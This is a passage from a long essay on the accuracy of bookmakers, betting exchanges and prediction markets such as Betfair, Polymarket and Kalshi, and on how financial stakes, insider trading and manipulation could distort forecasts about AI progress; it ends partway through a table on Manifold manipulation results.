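*National Sentiment and Economic Behavior* finds a similar effect in European football, where online bookmakers systematically misprice their own country's national team. It attributes this to supporters who overrate the team or bet on it out of loyalty. Similarly, if most of a bookmaker's customers admired one AI laboratory, the odds would probably overstate that laboratory's chance of releasing the best model.

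When two venues distort their prices differently, a customer may be able to profit without having any opinion about the event. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.20 on a team, and someone on an exchange will accept bets against it at 2.10. A customer stakes £100 with the bookmaker and takes a £105.77 bet against the team on the exchange, which charges a 2% commission on winnings:

| Result | Bookmaker | Exchange | Total |
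| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team wins | +£120.00 | −£116.35 | +£3.65 |
| Team doesn't win | −£100.00 | +£103.65 | +£3.65 |

Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2013) found that combining a bookmaker bet with an exchange bet could guarantee a profit in 19.2% of the football matches they studied. In each of those matches, the bookmaker offered longer odds than the exchange on at least one outcome, by enough to cover the commission. The bookmaker might have had a different opinion, reacted slowly to news, or used generous odds to attract customers. A sure profit doesn't show which odds were more accurate.

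### Odds as ordinary prices

The most complete account of these distortions treats a bookmaker like any other firm with some power to set its prices. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, start with a bookmaker that has no competitors and knows the true probability *p*. Its costs are a fraction μ of the money staked. If it offers odds *D* and customers stake *B*(*D*) in total, its expected profit is

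(1 − μ − *pD*)*B*(*D*).

Longer odds attract more money but cost more whenever the bet wins. The best compromise is

*D* = (ε / (ε + 1)) × (1 − μ)/*p*,

where ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which betting increases when the odds rise by 1%. The second factor gives the odds at which the bookmaker would break even. If customers are very sensitive to price, ε is large and the bookmaker has to offer nearly those odds. Otherwise it can offer much worse ones.

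Customers who back longshots are less sensitive to the odds. Whelan (2026), in *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets*, gives the example of a match in which Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley. An optimistic City supporter might put the chance at 90% and accept odds of 1.11, a ninth below the fair odds of 1.25. A Burnley supporter who also overestimates their team's chance by 10 percentage points, putting it at 30% instead of 20%, will accept odds of 3.33, a third below the fair odds of 5.

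If customers' beliefs are spread evenly over a range whose upper end is *H*, the formula becomes simple. According to Whelan's lecture *Monopoly and Oligopoly* (2026), the most profitable odds are

*D* = √((1 − μ)/*p* × 1/*H*).

This is the geometric average of the break-even odds and the worst odds that the most optimistic customer would accept. The table uses costs of 2% and assumes that the most optimistic customers overestimate each outcome's probability by six percentage points. Rescaling assumes that the event has only two possible outcomes.

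| Bookmaker's belief | Fair odds | Odds offered | Quoted probability | Rescaled | Average loss for customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.07 | 93.9% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.19 | 83.8% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.87 | 53.5% | 50.0% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 5.00 | 4.34 | 23.0% | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 10.00 | 7.83 | 12.8% | 12.0% | 21.7% |

The bookmaker in this table knows every probability exactly and faces no inventory risk or insiders, but its odds still exaggerate the chances of unlikely outcomes. Rescaling removes only part of the error. The formula doesn't include the lower end of the range of beliefs, because people who think the outcome that unlikely don't buy the bet at any odds the bookmaker would offer. On an exchange, they can take the other side and push the price down. If a bookmaker offered odds on an AI disaster, its most alarmed customers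 would influence the price, but people who thought the disaster nearly impossible would have no direct effect on it.

Hegarty and Whelan test the theory on more than 80,000 European football matches, using two kinds of bet on the same games. High-street and online retail bookmakers dominate ordinary bets on a home win, an away win or a draw. The second kind, the Asian handicap, subtracts goals from the stronger team's score. It attracts professional gamblers who bet large amounts, and the bookmakers who serve them compete to offer the best odds. Hegarty and Whelan find a strong favourite-longshot bias in the ordinary bets and none in the Asian handicap bets. The published version, *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2026), uses a sample of over 150,000.

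Bookmakers' knowledge of the teams can't easily explain the difference, since the matches were the same. The difference could partly come from the customers, because professionals may have more realistic beliefs as well as more choice of bookmakers. Handicap bets also include few extreme longshots, where the bias in ordinary bets is largest. And we can't infer the cause from the bias alone, because one of the papers in Whelan's list *Research on Economics of Sports Betting* derives a favourite-longshot bias from bookmakers' risk aversion.

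### What keeps the distortion small?

Skilled bettors are one limit on how far a bookmaker's spread can differ from its forecast. At the usual American football terms, a customer has to win 52.4% of bets to profit. If the spread gave favourites less than a 47.6% chance of beating it, anyone could profit by always betting against them. Bookmakers stayed within that limit for favourites as a whole but went slightly past it for away favourites. Betting against every away favourite over those 21 seasons would have won 53.3% of the time, for an average profit of about 2% of the money at risk.

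This limit depends on the bookmaker's margin, which is narrow on point spreads. In the table above, all the odds are below the fair odds, so even someone who knew the true probabilities would have no profitable bet. Skilled bettors can't correct errors within the margin.

Competition between bookmakers can reduce the margin. Whelan's lecture extends the model to several identical firms that all offer the same odds and choose how many bets to take. With five firms, the average loss from backing the 20% outcome falls from 13.2% to 6.1%, and the quoted probability falls from 23.0% to 21.3%. For the 80% outcome, the loss falls from 4.5% to 2.9%. With a very large number of firms, customers would lose only the 2% that covers costs, and the favourite-longshot bias would disappear. Retail bookmakers compete mostly through marketing and promotions, according to Hegarty and Whelan, which leaves more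 of the bias in place.

Retail bookmakers also limit or ban customers who seem to be looking for the best odds. Sure profits can persist partly because a customer who keeps taking them may soon lose access to one of the two venues. These restrictions protect the bookmaker from losses to skilled bettors, but also shut out the information that their bets would have revealed.

The Glosten–Milgrom example shows roughly how much banning informed customers slows the dealer's learning. With one informed customer in five, the dealer's belief typically went from 30% to 90% in about 38 trades when the event was going to happen. If the dealer bans enough informed customers that only one customer in twenty is informed, it can sell at 32p and buy at 28p. Those prices look much better, but the dealer now needs about 600 trades to learn the same thing. With no informed customers, it could buy and sell at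 30p indefinitely and learn nothing.

A football bookmaker that turns away skilled customers can still copy prices from bookmakers that accept them, much as Strumpf's New York bookmakers followed the legal odds in Nevada. On a specialized question about AI, there may be nobody to copy, and a dealer that turned away the few people who knew the answer would have only its own opinion to go on.

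## Are exchanges more accurate than bookmakers?

An exchange takes no side in its customers' bets, so it has little reason to turn away well-informed ones. Betfair does charge its biggest winners 20% of a year's net profit above £25,000 and 40% above £100,000, but according to Whelan, many stay for the narrow spreads. If bookmakers make their odds less accurate by shading them and banning customers, exchange prices should predict the same events better.

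Smith, Paton and Vaughan Williams looked at 799 races in 2006. The bookmakers' odds showed the favourite-longshot bias and Betfair's average odds didn't. Franck, Verbeek and Nüesch (2010), in *Prediction Accuracy of Different Market Structures*, compared Betfair with eight bookmakers on 5,478 matches in Europe's top football leagues. Their Brier scores were:

| Outcome | Betfair | Bookmakers' average |
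| --- | --- | --- |
| Home win | 0.2221 | 0.2235 |
| Away win | 0.1714 | 0.1730 |

Betfair won on both, by a margin that first appears in the third decimal place.

### What is a gap of 0.0014 worth?

Brier scores for football forecasts are close together because most of the score comes from the unpredictability of the game. In a sample of English matches discussed below, 43% ended in home wins. Someone who knew nothing about the teams and gave every home team a 43% chance of winning would score 0.245. If home wins were about as common in Franck's sample, the bookmakers' knowledge of the teams improved their score by only about 0.022. Betfair improved on the bookmakers' score by another 0.0014, which is about 6% of that gain.

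The gap looks larger in percentage points. On average, misstating a probability adds the square of the error to the score. If Betfair's probabilities were exactly right, a gap of 0.0014 would mean that the bookmakers were typically off by √0.0014, or 3.7 points. They might, for example, quote 23.7% for an outcome with a 20% chance. That would shorten the odds from 5.0 to 4.2, and anyone who backed the outcome would lose 16% of their stake on average. With errors that size, luck would typically move the gap by about 0.0005 over 5,478 matches, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

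Franck and colleagues also tested whether bettors could profit from the difference. Someone betting with a randomly chosen bookmaker would have lost 12.4% on average. Betting only when Betfair gave the outcome a higher probability than the bookmaker did would have cut the average loss to 2.8%, so Betfair's prices helped identify the bookmakers' better odds. Betfair's greater accuracy may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the rule would also have skipped many longshots simply because bookmakers offer poor odds on them.

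Franck and colleagues caution that exchanges may be more accurate because better-informed bettors choose them. If so, the same people could have improved a bookmaker's odds had the bookmaker let them bet. An exchange for AI questions would have this advantage only if it attracted people who know something about AI.

### Bookmakers, exchanges and tipsters

The English matches come from Reade (2014), in *Information and Predictability*, who collected forecasts for 7,622 games in the top five divisions between 2011 and 2014. An average of 51 bookmakers quoted odds on each game, along with two or three exchanges. Reade also had predictions from tipsters, users of an odds-comparison website who posted their picks without staking anything on them. These are the Brier scores for home wins:

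| Division | Exchanges | Bookmakers | Tipsters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premier League | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.242 |
| Championship | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.297 |
| League One | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.303 |
| League Two | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.309 |
| Conference Premier | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.315 |

Bookmakers and exchanges were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, and the tipsters were far less accurate. But the tipsters only picked outcomes, so Reade used the share who picked each outcome as their forecast probability. That share can be far from the probability the tipsters have in mind. If they all think the home team has a 50% chance and every other result is less likely, they will all pick the home team, and the share will be 100%. When the share picking an outcome rose by ten points, the outcome happened only about three points more often. For bookmakers and exchanges, a ten-point rise in the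 quoted probability went with a rise of about ten points.

A fairer test is how often each source's top pick was correct. The tipsters' top pick was correct 53% of the time in the Premier League and 40% in League Two, compared with 55–56% and 44% for the other two sources. Across the five divisions, the tipsters were two to four percentage points worse, a much smaller gap than the Brier scores suggest.

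The choice of scoring rule also matters in Reade's figures. By mean absolute error, the tipsters beat both the bookmakers and the exchanges on almost everything. Their error for Premier League home wins was 0.388, compared with 0.414 for the exchanges and 0.419 for the bookmakers. Absolute error rewards extreme forecasts, and the tipsters' shares were more extreme than the probabilities anyone would honestly have given.

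Spann and Skiera reached a similar ranking in 2009, according to Reade. They compared Oddset, Germany's state-run bookmaker, with a play-money market and a tipster at the newspaper *Sport Bild*. The bookmaker and the market were about equally accurate, and the tipster was worse than both.

Reade may have found no gap where Franck did partly because bookmakers had learned to follow the exchanges. Older studies describe bookmakers who posted odds days before a match and generally left them alone. By Reade's time, constantly moving exchange prices had forced bookmakers to keep updating their odds, and some reportedly used Betfair to hedge their own bets. A bookmaker that copies Betfair will be as accurate as Betfair, and the exchange's traders could see the bookmakers' odds too. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that a bookmaker working alone could match a crowd.

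### Makers and takers on Betfair

The largest test of Betfair's own accuracy is Whelan's, which covers 200,622 football matches from 2022 to 2024. Whelan took the last price before kick-off for each home win, draw and away win, and checked whether the forecast errors depended on the price. A line fitted to the results implies that outcomes priced at a 5% chance happened about 5.2% of the time, and those priced at 90% about 89.8%. These differences are small enough to be chance. An earlier study of 1,004 Premier League matches found that Betfair prices slightly overstated favourites' chances. Whelan attributes that result to a small or unrepresentative sample.

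An error of 0.2 percentage points hardly matters for a 50% event, but for a 1% event it is the difference between one chance in 100 and one in 83. Few football results are that unlikely before kick-off, so even this enormous sample provides little evidence about how well exchanges price very rare events.

Even when prices are unbiased, some bettors can gain on average while others lose. Whelan's data record the order book every second, which shows who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). On 902,568 bets placed just before kick-off, takers lost 2.5% on average and makers gained 0.6%, after commission.

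Takers lose most on longshots. Suppose a team has a 10% chance and a taker backs it at odds that need an 11% chance to break even. On average, the taker loses about 9% of the money staked. The maker on the other side needs to win 89% of the time and wins 90%, for a gain of about 1%. The same one-point gap costs the backer of a longshot a much larger share of the stake than it costs the backer of a favourite. Actual losses on Betfair are smaller than in this example. In Whelan's model, which fits the data closely, takers lose about 5% on a bet with a 5% chance, far less than bettors lose on longshots with bookmakers.

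In the model, traders' beliefs are right on average, but each typically differs from the truth by about three points. Traders with the strongest opinions accept an existing offer to be sure of getting a bet, while those with milder opinions post an offer at better odds and risk nobody accepting it. Many traders whose beliefs are near the average stay out.

The same beliefs about an outcome can produce two quite different markets. If makers expect someone to accept their offers, they accept a small margin, and the narrow spread attracts more takers. Makers who expect few takers demand a large margin, which drives takers away, so their offers go unaccepted as they expected. Betfair's spreads are consistent with about 75% of the best offers being accepted. A new exchange for AI questions could get stuck with wide spreads even if plenty of people disagreed about the answers.

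Wide spreads don't necessarily make the forecast worse. In the model, the midpoint of the spread stays close to the true probability in both kinds of market. But this result depends on traders being right on average, which is a much safer assumption for football than for AI.

### Longshots late in a match

Betfair's prices become less reliable as a match goes on. Around the 87th minute, takers who bet on the least likely tenth of outcomes lost about 70% of their money. At a price of 3%, a loss that large means the outcome happened only about 0.9% of the time, ignoring commission. Makers who ended up holding longshots lost almost as much. The spread can't explain why both takers and makers lost, so the prices must have been too high. Takers who backed strong favourites in the second half made small profits.

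In 2012, the economist Lionel Page found the same pattern in 1,100 Intrade markets on American sports. Losses on longshots grew large in the last 15 minutes, and Page suggested that emotional tension distorts traders' judgment of probabilities. Whelan adds that people betting late in a match have only moments to think. If either explanation is right, the bias should be weaker for a contract on whether an AI system will be released by 31 December, because traders have days to consider their bets as the deadline approaches.

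Live prices can adjust accurately to major news. Croxson and Reade studied 160 matches with a goal just before half-time and found no way to profit by reacting to the goal during the break, because prices had already adjusted by the right amount. But a later study found that Betfair prices moved too far after a first goal by the favourite and not far enough after one by the outsider.

### Longshots on Kalshi and Polymarket

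Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found a favourite-longshot bias on Kalshi too. They explain its prices with a model in which informed traders (makers) post offers and uninformed traders accept them. The makers set their odds to earn a particular return after fees, so higher fees widen the spread. In Whelan's Betfair model, neither side is better informed and fees barely affect the odds. Under these models, the midpoint of the spread approximates the average belief of everyone who might trade on Betfair but is closer to the makers' own estimate on Kalshi, so the reasons to trust it differ.

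Polymarket has the most data and the least tidy results. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed about 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the question resolved. The answer for longshots depends on what gets equal weight:

| Equal weight for each | Bought below 10 cents | Bought at 90 cents or more |
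| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar spent | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Contract | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Event | +4.09% | +0.39% |

Polymarket groups related contracts, such as those for all the candidates in a presidential election, into an "event". Longshots had worse returns in events with many contracts, so their average return is positive when each event is counted once but negative when each contract is counted separately. Returns were even worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money. AI questions often come in such groups, with one contract for each laboratory or possible date, so the positive average for events may be a poor guide to them.

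The loss of 19% per dollar is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from −47% to +8%. It overstates the problem for someone who only wants a forecast, because it corresponds to an average price of about 1.2 cents for contracts that paid out about 1.0% of the time. That difference would matter a lot to a bettor or to someone estimating the risk of a disaster, but it would barely affect a Brier score.

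In *Polymarket-v1 Database*, Qin and Yang (2026) sorted trades into ten groups by price and compared each group's average price with its average payout. Prices below 40 cents were slightly too high, and prices above 40 cents were slightly too low. The largest error was just under one percentage point, for prices between 80 and 90 cents.

Polymarket's technology contracts, the category closest to AI, show a clearer bias than the platform as a whole. Bets on technology longshots lost 21% when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted contracts equally and 19% when they weighted by dollars, though only the 21% loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. Bets on sports longshots made money by both measures. Technology accounts for just 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket, so a reader who judges an AI price by the platform's overall record is relying mostly on results from sports, politics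 and cryptocurrency.

Weighted by dollars, bets on longshots lost 29% in the contracts with the most previous trading and 4–7% in the rest, so a lack of trading doesn't explain the losses well. Buyers who posted their own offer and waited still lost 18%, compared with 22% for those who accepted a seller's price. When each contract counts equally, those losses are 3.5% and 31%, which suggests that the bid-ask spread explains most of the loss in a typical contract but not in the contracts where people spend the most.

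Another possibility is that selling overpriced longshots ties up too much cash to be worthwhile. Polymarket lets traders in some events use the same cash to back several contracts when only one of them can pay out. If cash were the obstacle, longshots in those events should be closer to their fair price. But buyers of longshots in those events lost more, 26% compared with 10% in other events. Because this compares different events, it doesn't rule out the explanation, and it is weak evidence about contracts that take many years to resolve.

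The 10% of accounts most drawn to longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases, but their returns were about the same as everyone else's, so the losses don't fall mainly on habitual gamblers either.

### How wide are the spreads?

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured the gap between the best buying and selling prices in 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. As a share of the price, the gap was much wider for longshots. The last column converts the median gap into cents, using a price in the middle of each range.

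| Price range | Median spread, share of price | Spread in cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 cents | 18% | 0.9 |
| 10–20 cents | 13% | 2.0 |
| 40–60 cents | 4% | 2.0 |
| 80–90 cents | 2% | 1.9 |
| 90 cents or more | 0.5% | 0.5 |

Dubach suggests that makers charge more on longshots because they risk a large loss for a small gain. That may be part of the reason, but much of the pattern comes from measuring spreads as a percentage of price. A two-cent spread is a much larger percentage of 15 cents than of 85. Measured in cents, spreads were narrowest at the extremes. The data are also thinnest there, with 33 markets below 10 cents and only four above 90. A quarter of the markets below 10 cents had spreads of at least 40% of the price.

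The percentage spread still matters to anyone trying to correct a price. With a midpoint of 5 cents and a spread of 18%, a trader can sell at 4.55 cents and buy at 5.45. A trader who knows the true probability is 4.6% can't profit by selling, so the price can stay almost a tenth too high. With a 40% spread, the trader could sell only at 4 cents, so the price could stay at 5 cents even if the true probability were 4.1%. A bookmaker's margin lets errors persist in the same way, but on an exchange anyone can narrow the gap by posting a better offer.

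Markets with wide spreads can still produce accurate forecasts. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket's markets with wider spreads had lower (better) Brier scores, and they think this is because niche markets attract specialists and few casual bettors. The questions in those markets may also have been easier, and easy questions get good Brier scores even when the market works badly.

### Dealers inside the exchange

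Some of an exchange's customers act like dealers, offering both to buy and to sell in the hope of earning the spread. Like bookmakers, they may therefore quote prices that differ from their beliefs, to manage their inventory or to protect themselves against better-informed customers.

These traders supply most of the offers. On Polymarket, the top 1% of maker addresses accounted for 84% of the money traded by makers, according to Qin and Yang. That 1% still includes about 12,000 addresses, spread over 1.3 million markets and more than three years, and one person can control several addresses.

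The number of makers in a single market matters more for its price. To count them by size, Dubach squares each maker's share of the trading, adds the squares, and divides one by the total. Ten equal makers give 10. One maker with half the trading and fifty with 1% each give about 4, because the large maker's share accounts for nearly all of the total. The median market had the equivalent of about 32 equal makers. One market in ten had the equivalent of eight or fewer, and the most concentrated had two or three.

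When one program posts most of the offers on an obscure AI question and hardly anybody trades, the exchange's price is nearly a single modeler's estimate, because it mainly reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote the program. The main difference from a bookmaker is that the program's owner can't choose who trades against it. Anyone who spots a mistake can do so, up to the amount on offer, and can also post a better price.

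### When the bookmaker has the better price

Bookmakers have survived more than twenty years of competition from exchanges. Flepp, Nüesch and Franck (2017) argue that this is because a bookmaker always offers a bet, while an exchange needs somebody else to take the other side. They compared a bookmaker's odds with an exchange's on the same football matches and found that the bookmaker offered bettors better odds and returns when there was little money on the exchange.

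Reade's data fit this. Bookmakers' odds had an average overround of 7.1%, compared with 4.1% on Betfair. But on Betdaq, a much smaller exchange, the average was 13.1%. The median there was only 5.8%, so a minority of markets with very poor offers must have pulled the average up. With about fifty bookmakers competing, the best odds on a home or away win came from a bookmaker 94% of the time.

These findings concern the odds available to customers, which can be good without being accurate. But a very wide spread does make an exchange hard to read as a forecast. Suppose the only offers on an AI milestone let a trader back it at odds of 3 or lay it at odds of 6. Those odds imply probabilities of 33% and 17%. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while averaging the odds first gives 4.5, or 22%, and a reader can't tell from the order book which is better. The two methods agree almost exactly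 on Betfair before a big match. A dealer quoting 3.8 for the milestone and 1.27 against it would at least narrow the range to between 21% and 26%, if it had some reason for its opinion.

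## How stakes and interests bend AI forecasts

A dealer that misjudges an AI milestone has to pay the customers who judged it better, while an expert who says 25% in an interview usually loses no money for being wrong. Both may have reasons to state a number they don't believe. Levitt could measure how far off bookmakers' point spreads were, but hardly any comparable evidence exists on AI forecasters.

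### Shares, launches and reputations

A dealer's inventory moves its price in a known direction, since a dealer that has already sold many contracts on an event charges more for the next one. AI forecasters have other things to gain or lose, and most of these could push a forecast either way:

| Stake | Reason for a higher number | Reason for a lower number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in a laboratory | Powerful AI will be worth more | Dangerous AI may have to stay unreleased |
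| Product plans | The next launch sounds more important | Customers may put off buying today's model |
| Fundraising | Investors and donors pay for what seems urgent | Investors may fear lawsuits |
| Regulation | Strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more | Strict rules may delay the laboratory's own releases |
| Public reputation | Warnings get attention | False alarms look foolish |
| An earlier forecast | The earlier number was high | The earlier number was low |

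Several of these interests conflict at Anthropic. The company has filed to sell shares to the public and already has a Nasdaq ticker, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026). Investors who expect AI to do most research soon should pay more for those shares. But models held back for safety reasons earn no revenue (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous*, 2026), so a high estimate of the risk could lower the share price.

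Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026. Giving up revenue is better evidence of real worry than writing an essay, though a pause might also win the trust of customers and regulators. Faridi reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for constraints on the most advanced systems. We would expect such a call both from a company that fears its own models and from one that wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford, so it is weak evidence of either motive.

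People outside the companies' management have stakes too. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, and a campaigner has a reason to prefer numbers that support the campaign. Safety organizations raise money from people who worry about AI. An evaluator such as METR depends on laboratories for continued access, which might make it more lenient with them.

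### What a wrong number costs

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 10 on an event that really has a 20% chance. Each £1 bet returns £2 on average, so a customer who stakes £10,000 costs the bookmaker an average of £10,000. The bookmaker will soon correct its odds or ban the customer. An expert who makes the same mistake by forecasting 10% loses no money. Skilled bettors limit how wrong a bookmaker's odds can be, but nothing similar limits an expert who takes no bets, which is the main reason the evidence on bookmakers doesn't apply to AI forecasters.

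A proper scoring rule can replace the losing bets, but only if the forecaster cares enough about the score. Suppose someone believes the probability is *p* and states *q*. They gain *s* × *q* from stating a high number and lose *w* times their Brier score. Their expected payoff is

*sq* − *w*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²],

which is largest at

*q* = *p* + *s*/(2*w*).

If each extra percentage point is worth £1 to a forecaster, *s* is £100. They then overstate the probability by 5 points when *w* is £1,000 and by 25 points when *w* is £200. If nobody scores their forecasts, *w* is zero, and they can overstate the probability by as much as their audience will believe.

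For most experts, *w* is small but not zero. Lifland and Kokotajlo publicly graded their own scenario, and other forecasters would have noticed dishonest grading. A company can be sued over false statements in its S-1, so Anthropic's statement there is more credible than a remark in an interview. But for a forecast about 2050, any penalty would come too late to influence the forecaster much.

The formula also assumes that forecasters know what they really believe. A bookmaker can keep its private estimate separate from its odds, but someone who has spent years at a laboratory may sincerely come to believe the convenient number. Scoring can't make that person's forecast more honest, because they already report what they believe. It can only show, after enough questions have resolved, that their forecasts tend to be wrong in one direction.

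### How would anyone detect the bias?

Suppose a laboratory's forecasts are all near 50% and five points too high. Over 400 independent questions, luck would typically move the share of events that happen by 2.5 points, so the bias would be two standard errors from zero. Levitt's 4,793 games were enough to detect a bias of less than two points. No AI laboratory has published hundreds of resolved forecasts, so for now the claim that laboratories distort their probabilities is mostly suspicion.

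Comparing employees with outsiders wouldn't settle whether financial stakes bias forecasts either. If employees give earlier dates for AGI, their shares might have influenced them, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job at a laboratory. Employees may also know things that outsiders don't.

The best available evidence suggests that forecasters can be too suspicious of AI laboratories. In early 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress that year, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Many respondents thought laboratories would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, because such scores would bring more scrutiny. The median forecast was 62%, but the best reported score was 82%. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and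 nuclear risks from medium to high, but it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents made that error mainly because they underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, and to a small extent because they exaggerated OpenAI's incentive to underreport.

These cases don't rule out underreporting elsewhere, since outsiders can't count the results a laboratory keeps to itself. But they do show that adjusting a laboratory's number for a suspected motive can make a reader's estimate less accurate. Forecasters also don't always hold to their earlier forecasts, as the AI Futures Project showed when it replaced the model behind AI 2027.

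### When the laboratory decides the answer

An AI laboratory can sometimes decide the result of a forecasting question about itself. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for persuasion, the ability of its models to change people's minds, from medium to high during 2025. The levels came from OpenAI's own 2023 framework for tracking catastrophic risks. The median forecast was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so AI Digest couldn't resolve the question as yes or no, according to Epoch AI, and the forecasts went unscored.

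There is no evidence that OpenAI removed the category because of the forecast, or to avoid a "high" rating. The case matters because laboratories can remove categories, and they might do so more often when the answer would embarrass them. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to each of 100 such questions, and 40 would have come out yes. If laboratories drop the category in half of those 40 cases and in none of the others, 80 questions remain and 20 of them (25%) come out yes. The forecaster was right about the risk but looks too alarmed, with a Brier score of 0.210. Someone who had said 25% throughout would get a better score of 0.188. Over time, forecasters would score better by predicting which ratings laboratories will publish.

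The survey's other three questions about OpenAI's risk levels all resolved yes, but they too depended on OpenAI's classification of its own models. Markets have the same weakness. The Solflare market on AGI depends on an announcement by OpenAI. A Polymarket contract on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 required Google to announce publicly that the model was available, according to the rules listed on Struct. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI use Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. According to Asterisk, AI experts don't consider Arena credible. A laboratory could presumably tune a model to win votes there.

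### Laboratory employees who bet

A market also has a conflict of interest if the people who control an outcome can bet on it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, says OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. The data company Unusual Whales also flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts that looked like the work of people with inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Thirteen of the accounts, none of which had traded before, opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's web browser and bet a total of $309,486 on its date. That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't identify the traders or prove that they worked at OpenAI.

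In the best-documented case, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that a Google software engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on which people would top Google's annual list of search trends, not on AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). But Gizmodo reported that the same account also made over $150,000 by picking the exact launch day of Gemini 3.0. The contract for one possible date, 25 November, had only 271 traders and $106,000 in trades. In a market that small, one well-informed person could easily set the price.

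The charges rest on the claim that the engineer used confidential information in breach of a duty, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). On that theory, someone who works out a launch date from public clues could still legally bet on it. The engineer's lawyers have told the court they are considering several defences, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

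OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. Google called such betting a serious breach of its policies. Polymarket recently rewrote its rules to exclude people who might have confidential information about a contract or could influence its outcome, according to Grantham-Philips. Kalshi bans insider trading and has expelled two customers for it. Its chief executive argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*), although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

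### Do insiders improve the price?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to praise his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", and told an interviewer that it was good for people to have an edge. A reader who wants the best forecast and doesn't care who profits should partly agree, because an insider who buys at 20 cents, knowing that the launch is tomorrow, moves the price towards the truth.

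The value of insider betting to readers depends on what the insiders reveal and how early. If insiders were behind the browser bets, readers got at most 40 hours' notice of a product launch. It would be far more useful to learn of a laboratory's worrying test results from a market price months before publication, but the AI markets that Asterisk surveyed are mostly for bets on which laboratory will have the top model on a certain date.

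That benefit is small, and insiders also take money from other traders, who may leave or post worse offers. The price could then be more accurate in the last two days before a launch but less accurate in the preceding months. Insiders who can influence the outcome create a worse problem. Suppose a contract on a release by 30 June costs 80 cents, and an employee can delay the release by a day, to 1 July. With $10,000, the employee can buy 50,000 "no" contracts at 20 cents, if enough are on offer, and make $40,000 by causing the delay. The market's 80% forecast was reasonable before the employee had this incentive to delay the release.

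The operator of an exchange may not be neutral either. Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms* that several prediction markets also have trading operations, which regulators are examining. An exchange that trades against its own customers is partly a dealer, so it has a dealer's reasons to quote a price it doesn't believe.

### What it takes to move a price

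Someone who wants the public to see a particular probability can also try to move the market price by betting. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators* quotes the writer Matt Yglesias, who argued that polluters might gladly lose money in proposed climate markets if the resulting prices weakened support for clean-energy laws. An AI company facing regulation could bet at a loss for the same reason.

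Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that someone who trades to move the price rather than to make money is, on average, a source of profit for everyone else. In their model, other traders know that a manipulator may be present but not which price the manipulator wants. The less certain they are about that target, the more they gain from being informed, so more traders study the question and the average price can become more accurate. The model requires traders with enough money and interest to respond, which an obscure AI market may not have.

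Hanson also helped to test manipulation in the laboratory, with Oprea, Porter and colleagues. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, traders with private information traded simple assets while observers estimated the assets' value from prices alone. Prices improved the observers' estimates. In a second version, some traders also cared about what the observers would conclude, and they tried to manipulate the price. Research of this period generally suggested that markets could withstand such attempts, but *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2010) found that determined manipulators with enough money could destroy the information in prices and mislead observers. The manipulators mainly affected completed trades, so open offers in the order book remained informative.

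Experiments like these usually have students trading on artificial questions, such as the number of balls in an urn. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 real markets on Manifold instead, including many on AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five points, or enough "no" shares to lower it by five, or did nothing. This created a gap of ten points between the first two groups, which then shrank as other traders responded:

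| Time since the trade | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
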